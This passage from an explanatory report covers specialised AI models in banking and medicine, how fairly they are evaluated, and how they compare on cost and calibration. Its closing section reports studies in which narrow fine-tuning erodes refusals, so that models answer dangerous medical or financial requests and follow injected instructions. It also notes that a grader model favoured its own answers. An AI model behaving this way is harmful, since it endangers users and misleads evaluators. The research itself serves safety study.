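A gap of ten seconds becomes about 6, a day about 74 and a year about 121. The formula keeps small differences between recent events and compresses those between older ones. The model also receives the hour, day of the week and day of the month, since salaries and rent tend to follow the calendar.

One part of the model turns each event into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the customer's profile, which includes account type and region. A third part combines these lists into one that summarizes the customer.

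### Masked training, and one model for many tasks

BloombergGPT learned by predicting the next token. PRAGMA learns by filling in gaps. The training software hides 15% of individual tokens, 10% of whole events and 10% of the keys' values, and the model has to predict what is missing. Leaving out some technical refinements, the loss is

L = − Σ log p(hidden token | everything visible)

where the sum covers only the hidden tokens. The model can use events on both sides of a gap. If it sees rent payments in January and March, for example, it can work out that a hidden payment in February was probably rent. This method is poorly suited to writing text, but it works well for summarising a complete history.

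Revolut then adapts the same pretrained model to each task. The quickest way is to keep its parameters fixed and train a simple formula on the customer summaries, which usually takes a couple of minutes. For better results, the bank uses LoRA to train an adapter 2–4% of the model's size for each task.

The largest version has 1 billion parameters and took about two weeks to pretrain on 32 GPUs, which would cost around $54,000 at $5 per GPU-hour. But few companies could repeat the work, because few have the data. *Inside PRAGMA*, an independent commentary, also concludes that the paper gives enough detail to rebuild the model and that the obstacle is access to the customer records.

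### What a gain of 130% means

Ostroukhov and colleagues compared the 1-billion-parameter model with models that Revolut had built for each task separately. They withheld the actual scores as commercially sensitive and gave only relative changes:

| Task | Measure | Change from Revolut's task-specific model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting loan defaults | Precision-recall area | +130.2% |
| Predicting who will open a reminder message | Precision-recall area | +79.4% |
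| Detecting fraud | Recall | +64.7% |
| Recommending products | Average precision | +40.5% |
| Recognising recurring payments | F1 | +5.6% |
| Predicting which customers will be profitable | Precision-recall area | +1.8% |
| Detecting money laundering | F0.5 | −47.1% |

(For money laundering, the team trained only a simple formula on the model's summaries. The other rows use LoRA.)

Precision is the share of applicants flagged as likely defaulters who do default, and recall is the share of defaulters whom the model flags. If a lender flags more people, recall rises but precision usually falls. The precision-recall area summarises this trade-off in one number, where 1 is perfect and a random model scores about the same as the default rate.

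A gain of 130.2% means the new score is 2.302 times the old one. An old score of 0.10 would become 0.23, which is useful but weak, while 0.30 would become 0.69, which is excellent. The old score cannot have been higher than about 0.43, or the new one would exceed 1. Without the scores, nobody outside Revolut can tell where in this range the model falls.

Another measure of the same predictions, the ROC area, rose by 12.4%, compared with 130%. The ROC area is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen customer who repays. A 12.4% increase would, for example, raise it from 0.70 to 0.79, which is still a large improvement for a bank.

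Most of the gain does not seem to come from pretraining. Ostroukhov and colleagues also trained the 100-million-parameter version for credit scoring alone, starting from random parameters. The pretrained version scored 13.0% higher than this one and 98.0% higher than Revolut's older model. The version without pretraining must therefore have beaten the older model by about 75%:

1.980 ÷ 1.130 ≈ 1.75

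A model that reads the full record of events has a big advantage even if it is trained for only one task. Pretraining adds to this and lets a bank use one model for many tasks. Model size matters less for some tasks. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting businesses' cash flow, notes that PRAGMA's results on recurring payments barely changed when the model became a hundred times larger.

### Why PRAGMA did badly at detecting money laundering

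Suppose a criminal pays £900 into each of ten people's accounts, and each person sends £850 on to the same company. Each customer's transaction history looks ordinary on its own, since people often receive money and pay a bill soon afterwards. The suspicious pattern is that ten apparently unrelated customers paid the same company in the same week. PRAGMA reads one customer's history at a time, so it cannot connect the ten payments.

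Revolut's existing system does use features that connect customers' records. This system was the baseline for the 47.1% fall. The measure, F0.5, combines precision P and recall R but gives more weight to precision:

F0.5 = 1.25PR ÷ (0.25P + R)

A detector with 80% precision and 40% recall scores 0.67, while one with 40% precision and 80% recall scores 0.44. Favoring precision makes sense because investigators must check every alert.

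The comparison put PRAGMA at somewhat of a disadvantage. Fine-tuning the model with LoRA improved its results on every other task, and might have narrowed the gap here too. Revolut also had a large set of laundering cases, so its existing system had less need for pretraining. But fine-tuning cannot recover connections that are missing from the input. Ostroukhov and colleagues regard these missing connections as the more important cause of the gap and plan to work on them.

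### Nubank's and Mastercard's models

Nubank, a digital bank based in Brazil, has gone further in using a transaction model. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes nuFormer, which learns by predicting the next token in a customer's payments and uses special tokens for amounts and dates. A payment written as text takes about 55 tokens, so a model that can read 2,048 tokens at once could read only 37 payments. Nubank's format needs about a quarter as many tokens, so the model can read several months of spending.

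Nubank combines this history with 291 conventional features, such as average spending over a period and credit bureau scores. When predicting defaults, nuFormer had an area under the ROC curve 1.25% higher than Nubank's previous model, which used the same features in a large set of decision trees. That increase would raise an area of 0.800 to 0.810. Nubank says this is three times the improvement it usually sees from a successful new model.

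The figure is not directly comparable with Revolut's 130%, which uses a different measure. Comparing the gains in ROC area, 1.25% for Nubank and 12.4% for Revolut, is fairer, but they involve different customers and different older models. Nubank's older model had been trained on 203 million examples and would have been hard to beat. Nubank also uses nuFormer to make live credit decisions for all its customers in one market, more than 100 million people, while Revolut has not reported using its model this way.

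In a smaller experiment, a model that used only the transaction history did worse than one that used only the conventional features, and a model that combined them did better than both. This suggests that a bank could improve PRAGMA's laundering results by supplying information about connected accounts as extra features. When the team gave payments as text to two general language models from the Qwen family, the results were about 0.4% below nuFormer's and training took 3.7 and 9 times as long.

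Mastercard sees payments from many banks but has published much less. *Meet Mastercard's new generative AI model* (Flinter, 2026) describes a "large tabular model" that learns from billions of transactions with personal data removed. Mastercard plans to expand the training data to hundreds of billions of transactions and add records of fraud and disputed payments. One aim is to reduce false alarms about rare but legitimate purchases, such as a wedding ring. Flinter reports that the model does this better than standard methods but gives no figures.

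Revolut, Nubank and Mastercard don't let outsiders download their models. Revolut and Nubank use theirs for their own customers, and Mastercard is preparing to give teams across the company access to its model. Mastercard is the closest of the three to being a model vendor, because it wants to build the model into its security, loyalty and small-business services. Banks that buy those services would depend on a model they cannot inspect. *CADENCE* lists similar models from the card network Visa and from Featurespace, a fraud-detection company.

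### When a model already knows what happened

Investors usually test a trading strategy with a backtest, which runs it on past data and calculates what it would have earned. The result is misleading if the strategy uses a model that learned during training what happened next, a problem known as look-ahead bias.

Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave Llama 2 the text of a September 5, 2019 earnings call by Zoom, the video-calling company, and asked what risks the company would face in 2020. The answer included the "COVID-19 pandemic", a term that did not yet exist. In a wider test on calls from September to November 2019, "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of the answers.

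These cases are easy to spot because the model used a word from the future. A trading model could do more damage by recommending Zoom's shares, because the recommendation would look like good judgement. In Sarkar and Vafa's tests, telling the model to ignore later events did not solve the problem. Hiding company names was also unreliable, since a model could still identify the company from 70% of the passages.

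Newer models have the same weakness. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved during 2022 without giving it any data. The correlation between its ranking of the shares and the real one was 0.69, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what guessing would produce. For dates after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. *Profit Mirage* (2025) found that several trading agents' impressive returns disappeared when they were tested on dates after the period their models had learned about.

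These were general models, but training on financial text could easily make the problem worse. BloombergGPT's financial documents run from 2007 to July 2022, so a backtest on any of those years would be suspect. When Wu and colleagues measured how well the model predicted financial text, they avoided this problem by using only documents written after the training data ended.

A trading test can do the same, but the period after a model's training is short. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) calls this a trap, because long backtests are contaminated and short ones contain too little data to be reliable. Luck has a large effect over a single year. In Wang's experiments, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random choices ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

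Li, Wang and Ma try to remove the memory while the model is answering. Their software runs the model once with the financial data and once with a prompt designed to bring out what it remembers. It then combines the scores that the model gives to each possible next token:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

Suppose "buy" leads "sell" by 2 points when the model is given the data and by 3 points when it answers from memory. With α = 0.5, the lead falls to 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points. The software sets α higher when the model seems unusually confident about a particular company and date. In tests on 2010–2020, the largest average correction to a model's returns was −67.1%. Results for 2025, which the models could not have memorized, changed little for the three larger models. This is encouraging, but the method depends on finding a prompt that brings out the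 memory.

A cleaner solution is to train models only on text from before the period they are tested on. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small models, each on text collected up to the end of a different year from 2013 to 2024. They asked the models whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's shares and compared the answers with the next day's returns. When each model rated only headlines from the year after its training data ended, a rating one standard deviation better was associated with a return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated headlines from every year, the figure was 0.330, about 17% more. The models still had some predictive power without training on later text, but they have only 1.3 billion parameters and are much less capable than the models an investor would want to use.

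Badly prepared data can expose a model to future information even if the model has memorized none. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good earnings news and bet against them after bad news. When the data matched headlines to prices by date alone, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When the rule could use each headline only from its actual time of publication, it lost 0.067% per trade. Many of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so the date-only test included trades based on news that had not yet been published.

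Transaction data can also expose a model to later events during training. Nubank found that its systems changed the date on the original transaction when customers paid off a "buy now, pay later" purchase early. A credit model trained on those records could have learned from a repayment that had not happened at the time of the decision. Nubank now gives the model each transaction as it stood on the day of the decision and compares records with older copies to find such changes.

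### Explaining why an applicant was refused

Besides meeting bank supervisors' requirements, a lender may have to explain its decisions to the people they affect. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons. Under its implementing regulation, telling applicants that their credit score was too low is not specific enough. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions.

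This is fairly easy with a traditional scorecard, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If each missed payment lowers an applicant's score by 30 points, three lower it by 90. The lender can list the features that lowered the score the most. Decision trees are harder to explain because features interact, but the inputs still have names such as "missed payments in the past year". Braithwaite and colleagues describe this older approach as "relatively interpretable".

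A transaction model replaces many of those features with a list of unnamed numbers. The largest version of PRAGMA uses 1,024 numbers at each position. If a simple formula turns these numbers into a credit score, a lender can calculate exactly how much each one contributed, but telling an applicant that number 212 was too low would not explain the score to them.

The lender could instead remove some events from the history and run the model again. If the predicted risk of default is 12% with the full history and 5% without three late payments, those payments are a plausible reason for the refusal. This method can also mislead if the lender removes events one at a time. The three payments may all give the model the same information, so removing only one might change nothing, and the lender would miss the real reason. The lender therefore has to decide in advance which events to remove together.

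An accurate explanation can also reveal a reason the lender should not have used. Payment descriptions may show that someone goes to a particular clinic or donates to a church, and a model can learn to associate such payments with default even if nobody intended it to. Ostroukhov and colleagues acknowledge that regulation limits which features a bank can use for some decisions. A bank can check a list of conventional features before training, but if the model uses free text, the bank also has to look for such patterns in the trained model.

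Nubank's combined design keeps some inputs that a lender can name, but the company found it could remove 90% of the conventional features that duplicated the transaction history without making the model less accurate. Removing them saves its engineers work, but it also makes decisions depend more on the part of the model that is hardest to explain. A lender could instead use a transaction model only to discover useful patterns, then turn those patterns into named features for a simpler model. In Nubank's smaller experiment, using only conventional features lowered the ROC area by about 1%, which gives a rough idea of how much performance a lender might give up for decisions that are easier to explain.

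## Do specialised models beat general ones?

Specialised models usually beat their own base models on tasks close to their training, but they beat current general models much less often. Many published comparisons don't show which a buyer should choose, because they omit an important competitor or give one side an advantage.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test compares a specialised model with its own base model, with a current general model, and with that general model given suitable documents and tools. The first comparison shows whether the training helped, the second whether a buyer could do better with a model already on sale, and the third whether retrieval could replace the training. Testers should also put equal effort into prompting each model and report the cost per answer.

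A specialised model can beat the general model it was built from and still lose to a newer general model. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 medical models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on eight sets of medical questions, many of them from exams. Twelve of the 13 did better than their base models. The best, BioMed-R1-8B, averaged 61.3%, compared with 51.5% for its base, Llama 3.1-8B. But Qwen3-8B, a newer general model without special medical training, averaged 66.0%. A buyer who compared BioMed-R1-8B only with its base model might choose it over a free general model of the same size that scored higher.

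Leaving out the base model's score is just as misleading. Developers used one training method, HuatuoGPT-o1, on both Qwen and Llama models. On questions drawn from real hospital records, the training raised Qwen's score from 40.4% to 41.0% and Llama's from 28.5% to 37.3%. Llama gained almost nine points and Qwen less than one, but the final scores alone would suggest that the method worked better on Qwen.

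A general model tested without documents may fail only because it lacks the right page. *InvestPhilBench* (Chen and Qu, 2026) describes FinanceBench, an older test of questions about company filings. GPT-4-Turbo answered 11% of the questions correctly without documents. With a search system, it still gave a wrong answer or none to 81%, but it did much better when the testers gave it the exact page. GPT-4-Turbo is long superseded, but a comparison is still unfair if only the specialised product has good search. In *MedKIT* (2026), which pairs general models with medical versions, supplying the right research abstracts was the strongest method on one task.

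Prompts matter when comparing models because two models may do best with different wording. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested medical versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, which are now mainly of historical interest. When each model was given its own best prompt, nearly all the medical language models failed to improve consistently on their base models. Using one prompt for all of them could make the medical training look more useful than it was. Strict marking can make it look less useful. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) found that medical models were more likely to give a correct answer in the wrong format, which a simple marking program would count as a mistake.

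### Finding errors in financial documents

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find mistakes in 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese. The team chose documents published after February 2025 to reduce the chance that a model had been trained on them. They used GPT-4o to insert the mistakes, and financial experts checked the results. Some mistakes were impossible dates or misused terms. The hardest were contradictions, such as a report that claims 10.9% growth while its own table shows 5.7%.

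A model had to pick out the faulty sentence and name the type of error. The scores are F1, which counts both missed errors and false alarms:

| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the base of both financial models | 9.85% |
| Fin-R1 (financial) | 3.19% |
| DianJin-R1-7B (financial) | 15.81% |
| Qwen3-8B (general) | 39.99% |
| Qwen3-14B (general) | 43.15% |
| GPT-4o (general) | 48.34% |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned on this task | 53.85% |
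| Human reviewers | 63.63% |

Financial training helped DianJin and hurt Fin-R1, and Qwen3-8B, a newer general model of about the same size, scored more than twice as high as either. He and colleagues conclude that the base model largely determines how good a specialised model can become. The results fit that explanation, although two models from one base are a small sample. Much of Qwen3-8B's advantage came from step-by-step reasoning. Without it, the model scored only 17.44%, barely better than DianJin.

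Training on the task itself worked much better than training on finance in general. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on more examples, made in the same way but without the expert checks, raised its score by 10.7 points and changed its results on other financial tasks by little more than two points at most. Some of the gain may have come from learning what GPT-4o's invented mistakes look like, so the improvement could be smaller on mistakes made by people.

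The table is a poor guide to today's general models, because its OpenAI results date from May 2025 and GPT-4o is now several generations old. A current general model might well beat the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, or might itself improve with the same training.

### Medical jargon, exams and patient records

The same specialised model can beat a general one on one medical task and lose to it on another. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical data. In one test, the models read part of a patient's record and had to choose the correct definition of a medical term from five options. The general model got 76.1% right and the medical one 74.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

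In the other test, the models had to judge whether a term was jargon that a layperson would probably not understand. The general model scored 58.8% and UltraMedical scored 53.1%. Guessing would score 50%. UltraMedical got 368 terms wrong that the general model got right, and in 367 of these cases it had labelled an ordinary term, such as "tablet" or "addiction", as jargon.

Keng and Sun then measured how much each internal part of the two models contributed to the answers. Mostly the same parts mattered in both, but UltraMedical relied too heavily on a few that favoured the answer "jargon". Reducing those parts' influence raised its score on this test to 56.1%. The medical training seems to have changed how UltraMedical weighs existing knowledge more than it added new knowledge about jargon. This result comes from only one pair of models, and Keng and Sun could not separate the effect of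 medical training in general from that of UltraMedical's particular data and methods.

Ren and colleagues tested the same pair and found that UltraMedical did clearly better on both the exam-style questions (57.9% against 51.5%) and the hospital records (40.9% against 28.5%). The two studies are compatible because UltraMedical's training improved its answers to clinical questions but not its ability to identify which words a patient would understand. That ability would matter more to a hospital that wanted to simplify letters to patients.

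Exam results can be a poor guide to how well a model handles patient records. MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, did about 17% better than its base model on exam-style questions but 27% worse on hospital records. Ren and colleagues conclude from such cases that gains on exams do not carry over to real clinical problems, but in their own figures 10 of the 13 medical models still beat their base models on the hospital records. All nine models built on Llama improved by more than 20%, while only one of the three built on Qwen2.5 improved, and only slightly.

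Medical training therefore seems to help most when the base model is weak at medicine. Smaller models may benefit more for the same reason. In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), MedGemma beat the general Gemma model in most medical specialties at 4 billion parameters. At 27 billion parameters, the benefit was less consistent, and MedGemma had no advantage in neurology, radiology or kidney medicine.

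The best evidence for medical training comes from Warner and colleagues, who ran 61 models on up to 30 tests. Their main measure, the win rate, reflects how often a model outscores the others. MedGemma beat Gemma at both sizes (0.378 against 0.321, and 0.502 against 0.461), and AntAngelMed, a 100-billion-parameter medical model, beat its base model (0.552 against 0.517). The larger Baichuan-M3 was slightly worse than its base model on questions with a fixed answer but clearly better on open-ended ones. General models from OpenAI and Google still ranked highest.

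*BRIDGE* (2025) tested models on text from real clinical practice and found that most medical models did worse than their general counterparts. It attributes this partly to outdated base models and partly to training on research papers instead of patient records. Developers can fix both problems, so the result reflects how they built those models more than the value of medical training itself. A hospital could also train a general model on its own data. For medical images, *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that general models fine-tuned for a task outperformed medical models used without fine-tuning.

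### Two studies of one product, with opposite results

OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool for doctors, lost to general models in one study and beat them in another within a few weeks. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues first reported the loss in a 2025 preprint, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, and *Nature Medicine* published an updated version in June 2026. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Google's Gemini scored 97.4% and OpenEvidence 89.6%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, OpenAI's GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%.

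OpenEvidence objected that the general models had probably seen the public test questions in training (known as contamination). Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that peer reviewers had raised the same concern. In response, the researchers added 100 questions from practising doctors, and other doctors judged the answers without knowing which system had written them. The general models won again. Contamination is a much weaker explanation for this result, because the new questions did not come from a public test. OpenEvidence also accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest, saying they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Eric Oermann, the study's senior researcher, said the team had followed the journal's disclosure rules.

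*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. In this study, 149 doctors compared answers from OpenEvidence and three general models that could search the web (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8), again without knowing which was which. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins was 24.7 percentage points higher than its share of losses. Claude and Gemini won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5 did much worse.

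OpenEvidence supplied most of the questions, ran the survey and paid the doctors, although independent researchers analysed the results. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors it contacted completed the survey. The general models received little help from prompting, and GPT-5.5's answers were usually shorter, which tended to lower its accuracy ratings. The result still has some value, because OpenEvidence also led on HealthBench questions and among doctors who had no account with it, though by smaller margins.

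The source of the questions may explain much of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues took most of their questions from OpenEvidence users, and they say the doctors' questions in the other study came from a hospital's version of ChatGPT. Each study therefore tested the systems on questions from people who already used the kind of tool that won. Doctors may look up a drug dose in one tool and discuss a difficult case in the other.

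Results from a third group support this explanation. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten systems in Chinese. OpenEvidence came first at interpreting laboratory reports but seventh on cases that stated the clinical question directly. Another medical system, Baichuan-M4, came first on those cases and overall. None of these studies compared OpenEvidence with its base model, so they can't show how much of its performance comes from medical training and how much from its search and software.

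### How a test can mislead

Contamination can raise a score a great deal. Suppose a model has memorised 30% of a test's answers and would normally get 80% of the questions right. It will score

0.3 + (0.7 × 0.8) = 86%

and appear better than an honest 84%. General models are exposed to this problem because they train on so much of the web. Specialised models are exposed too, because developers often fine-tune them on questions written for the same tests, as in the security training set described earlier that contained most of one test's questions. Using new documents, as He and colleagues did, is a good precaution, but it works only until developers train on those documents.

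Easy tests can also become saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish the systems. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, all ten systems correctly answered between 311 and 318 of 319 questions about medical guidelines. The same systems earned only 18% to 45% of the available points on the laboratory reports. A broad score can also hide mistakes. Chen and Qu asked models to reconstruct famous investors' decision procedures, and a Claude model earned 0.93 on a combined measure but only about 0.77 when the researchers checked each step.

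When a language model marks the answers, the score depends partly on which model is used. Ren and colleagues had two OpenAI models mark the same answers to HealthBench questions, and one gave a score of 0.247 while the other gave 0.420. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers when it acted as the judge.

A seller that writes its own test can choose tasks its product does well, even without meaning to, because it knows its customers' work best. CrowdStrike's figures for SafeMind have this weakness, and so would a general model's results on a test its developer designed. A buyer learns more by testing both models on a few hundred of its own past cases that neither seller has seen.

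### Why narrow tasks gain more

Specialised training suits tasks like sorting documents into categories and extracting names or dates, because the set of possible answers is small and a company can often collect thousands of examples that closely match the work. In *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024), GPT-4 scored 71.3 at finding disease names in text, and the best specialised system scored 90.0. GPT-4 is now obsolete, but the reason for the gap still applies. Much of the task is learning one set of labelling rules, such as whether "type 2" is part of a disease's name, and models learn these rules well from examples.

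Long reasoning is harder to improve because one mistake can spoil everything that follows. If a task takes 20 steps and each is right 95% of the time, all 20 are right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Raising the accuracy of each step to 99% would increase this to 82%. But the steps vary from case to case, and learning a field's vocabulary does little to improve the general skills that many of them require, such as arithmetic or keeping track of conditions.

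Chen and Qu describe this pattern in an earlier finance study, in which a fine-tuned model beat GPT-4 on simple language tasks but did worse on complex reasoning. He and colleagues found a similar split. Fine-tuning raised their model's score for finding contradictory dates from 46% to 67%, but raised its score for finding conflicting contract clauses only from 26% to 29%. Thomson's large gain on a test of legal agents suggests that training can still help with longer work when the training closely resembles the job.

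### Cost per correct answer

A less accurate model can be the better purchase if it is cheap and its mistakes do little harm. The cost per correct answer is

cost per answer ÷ share of answers that are correct

This ignores the harm done by wrong answers. If each mistake costs e to find and repair, or does e worth of damage, then the full cost per answer is

cost per answer + (share of answers that are wrong × e)

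The two models below are hypothetical:

| | Small specialised model | Large general model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per answer | $0.002 | $0.030 |
| Correct answers | 88% | 94% |
| Cost per correct answer | $0.0023 | $0.0319 |
| Full cost per answer if a mistake costs $0.10 | $0.014 | $0.036 |
| Full cost per answer if a mistake costs $5 | $0.602 | $0.330 |

The specialised model costs about one-fourteenth as much per correct answer. That makes it a good choice for tagging news articles, where a wrong tag does little harm. If a mistake costs $5, however, the general model is much cheaper overall. The two cost the same when

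e = (0.030 − 0.002) ÷ (0.94 − 0.88) ≈ $0.47

A mistake in a loan decision or a medical dose would cost far more than 47 cents. A specialised model that is both cheaper and more accurate is the better choice however much an error costs, provided it handles enough work to recover its training cost.

Companies should compare models by the cost of a finished answer rather than the price per token, because some models write much more than others. Warner and colleagues estimated that GLM-4.7, the best open-weight general model in their tests, cost more per question than the cheapest leading commercial models, partly because it wrote so much before answering. Baichuan-M3 was cheaper to run than its base model because it wrote less.

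### When a model should decline to answer

A company could also use both models, letting the cheap one answer when it is confident and sending the rest of the questions to the expensive one or to a person. This works only if the cheap model's confidence reliably indicates whether it is right. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

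Researchers usually measure this with expected calibration error. They sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, then gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. Its calibration error is (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6 percentage points, all from overconfidence. A model can become more accurate while becoming less well calibrated.

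Keng and Sun found that UltraMedical was more overconfident than its general counterpart on both jargon tests. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions can have a similar effect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after this training. On average, accuracy rose by 3.7% and calibration error by 13.1%. Most specialised language models are also trained this way, so some of their overconfidence may come from learning to follow instructions rather than from specialising in a field.

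Training can also improve calibration when that is its purpose. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence. Its calibration improved on new questions in the training subjects and on medical and legal questions, which the fine-tuning did not cover. The effect of specialisation therefore probably depends on what the training rewards, but few studies have tested this directly on models trained for one field.

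Ordinary scoring encourages guessing, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. Suppose a developer instead gives one point for a right answer, takes away three for a wrong one and gives zero for declining. If p is the probability of being right, answering pays only when

p − 3(1 − p) > 0

which means p must be above 75%. The penalty should reflect what a mistake would cost the customer. If the specialised model in the earlier example handed over every answer below 75% confidence but was badly overconfident, it would keep many of the wrong answers that the general model could have corrected.

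## Can training on narrow data make a model less safe?

Training on narrow data can make a model less safe, even if the data contains nothing harmful. The effect varies widely. Some medical models are almost as cautious as comparable general models, while others answer most of the dangerous questions researchers ask them. Data that is consistently wrong, or that an outsider has tampered with, can also teach a model new harmful behaviour.

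### Why refusals can disappear

A model trained only to predict text will not reliably refuse dangerous requests. Developers add that behaviour later by training the model on examples of refusals and on people's judgements of which answers are better. *LLM360 K2* (2025), which describes an open 65-billion-parameter model, reports that safety fine-tuning raised the model's share of safe responses by 26 percentage points, to 77%.

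Later training can make a model forget how to refuse requests, just as it can make it forget any other ability. The new examples may also teach the model to comply, because thousands of them show the assistant doing what the user asks and few or none show it refusing. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gives a similar explanation for the loss of refusals in some medical models.

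Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, examined how fine-tuning affects safety inside a model. Earlier research had found that refusal depends largely on one pattern in a model's internal activity, which grows stronger when a request is harmful. In a medical version of Llama 2, this pattern was about a quarter weaker than in the original chat model, and it separated harmful requests from harmless ones less clearly. The training had weakened the pattern without removing it, so a repair could build on what remained.

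### From harmless chat data to medical models

In a well-known early study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and used GPT-4 to rate the answers from 1 to 5 for harm. Fine-tuning raised the share of answers given the most harmful rating from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Training on deliberately harmful data raised GPT-3.5's share to about 90%.

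Safety weakened most consistently in categories that included malware, fraud and economic harm, which are close to the work of security and finance companies. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened it further.

Those models are long superseded, but newer open-weight models have the same weakness. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, wrote 1,100 dangerous medical questions on subjects such as covert poisoning and lethal overdoses, many of them phrased as a professional might phrase them. A language model judged whether each answer contained anything unsafe, and whether it gave instructions that someone could act on:

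| Model | Unsafe answers | Answers with usable instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (general) | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B (medical) | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 61.2% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (general) | 20.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-7B (medical) | 22.6% | 19.1% |

Every medical model in the table did worse than the general model from the same family, but the gap ranged from 2 points to 60. Medical training therefore need not make a model much less safe, and the developer's methods seem to matter more than the subject. In the previous section, UltraMedical beat its general counterpart on exam questions and hospital records, so a hospital that looked only at those scores would have chosen the less safe model. However, the test questions were extreme, so the percentages are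 weak evidence of how often an ordinary patient would get a dangerous answer.

Another test gave the opposite result for UltraMedical. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* found that medical training consistently made UltraMedical safer but made Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe less safe. A good score on one safety test is weak evidence of how a model will do on another, because a model may well refuse to make a robot harm a patient and still answer a question about poisons.

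The problem also affects the newer Qwen3 models. In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) pressured models over several turns of conversation and found that medical training lowered safety scores from 5.60 to 4.50 out of 10 for Qwen3-8B and from 6.40 to 4.85 for Qwen3-32B. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) reports that reformatting the answers in a harmless dataset was enough to improve or worsen safety after training.

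### Finance and security models

Chhabra and colleagues tested publicly available finance and medical versions of Gemma 2 9B, a general model. Given 100 plainly harmful requests, the finance version answered 21% and the medical version 1%. On a separate set of 142 harmful requests about finance, the finance version answered 72%, while a finance version of Llama 2 answered 8%. These figures show how much tuned models differ, but measuring how much safety each one lost would require the original chat models' scores on the same requests.

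In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) fine-tuned seven open models on 54,928 security instructions and answers. The training raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on a large set of security questions from 71% to 89%. But its resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker's text tricks a model into following the wrong instructions, fell from 0.95 to 0.15 on a scale where 1 is fully secure. All seven models became less secure in all ten categories tested. The dataset deliberately included malicious material and the models went through it ten times, so the results don't reliably predict what would happen if a company trained a model on vulnerability reports and official guidance.

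A security model has to discuss attacks, so its developer may want it to refuse less. An analyst removing malware gets little help from a model that won't explain how the malware hides. Fewer refusals on a standard safety test can therefore be intentional, especially if the vendor limits who may use the model. But no developer wants a security model to follow instructions hidden in the material it reads. For a model that regularly reads attackers' emails and files, becoming less resistant to such instructions could be more serious than refusing less.

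### Emergent misalignment

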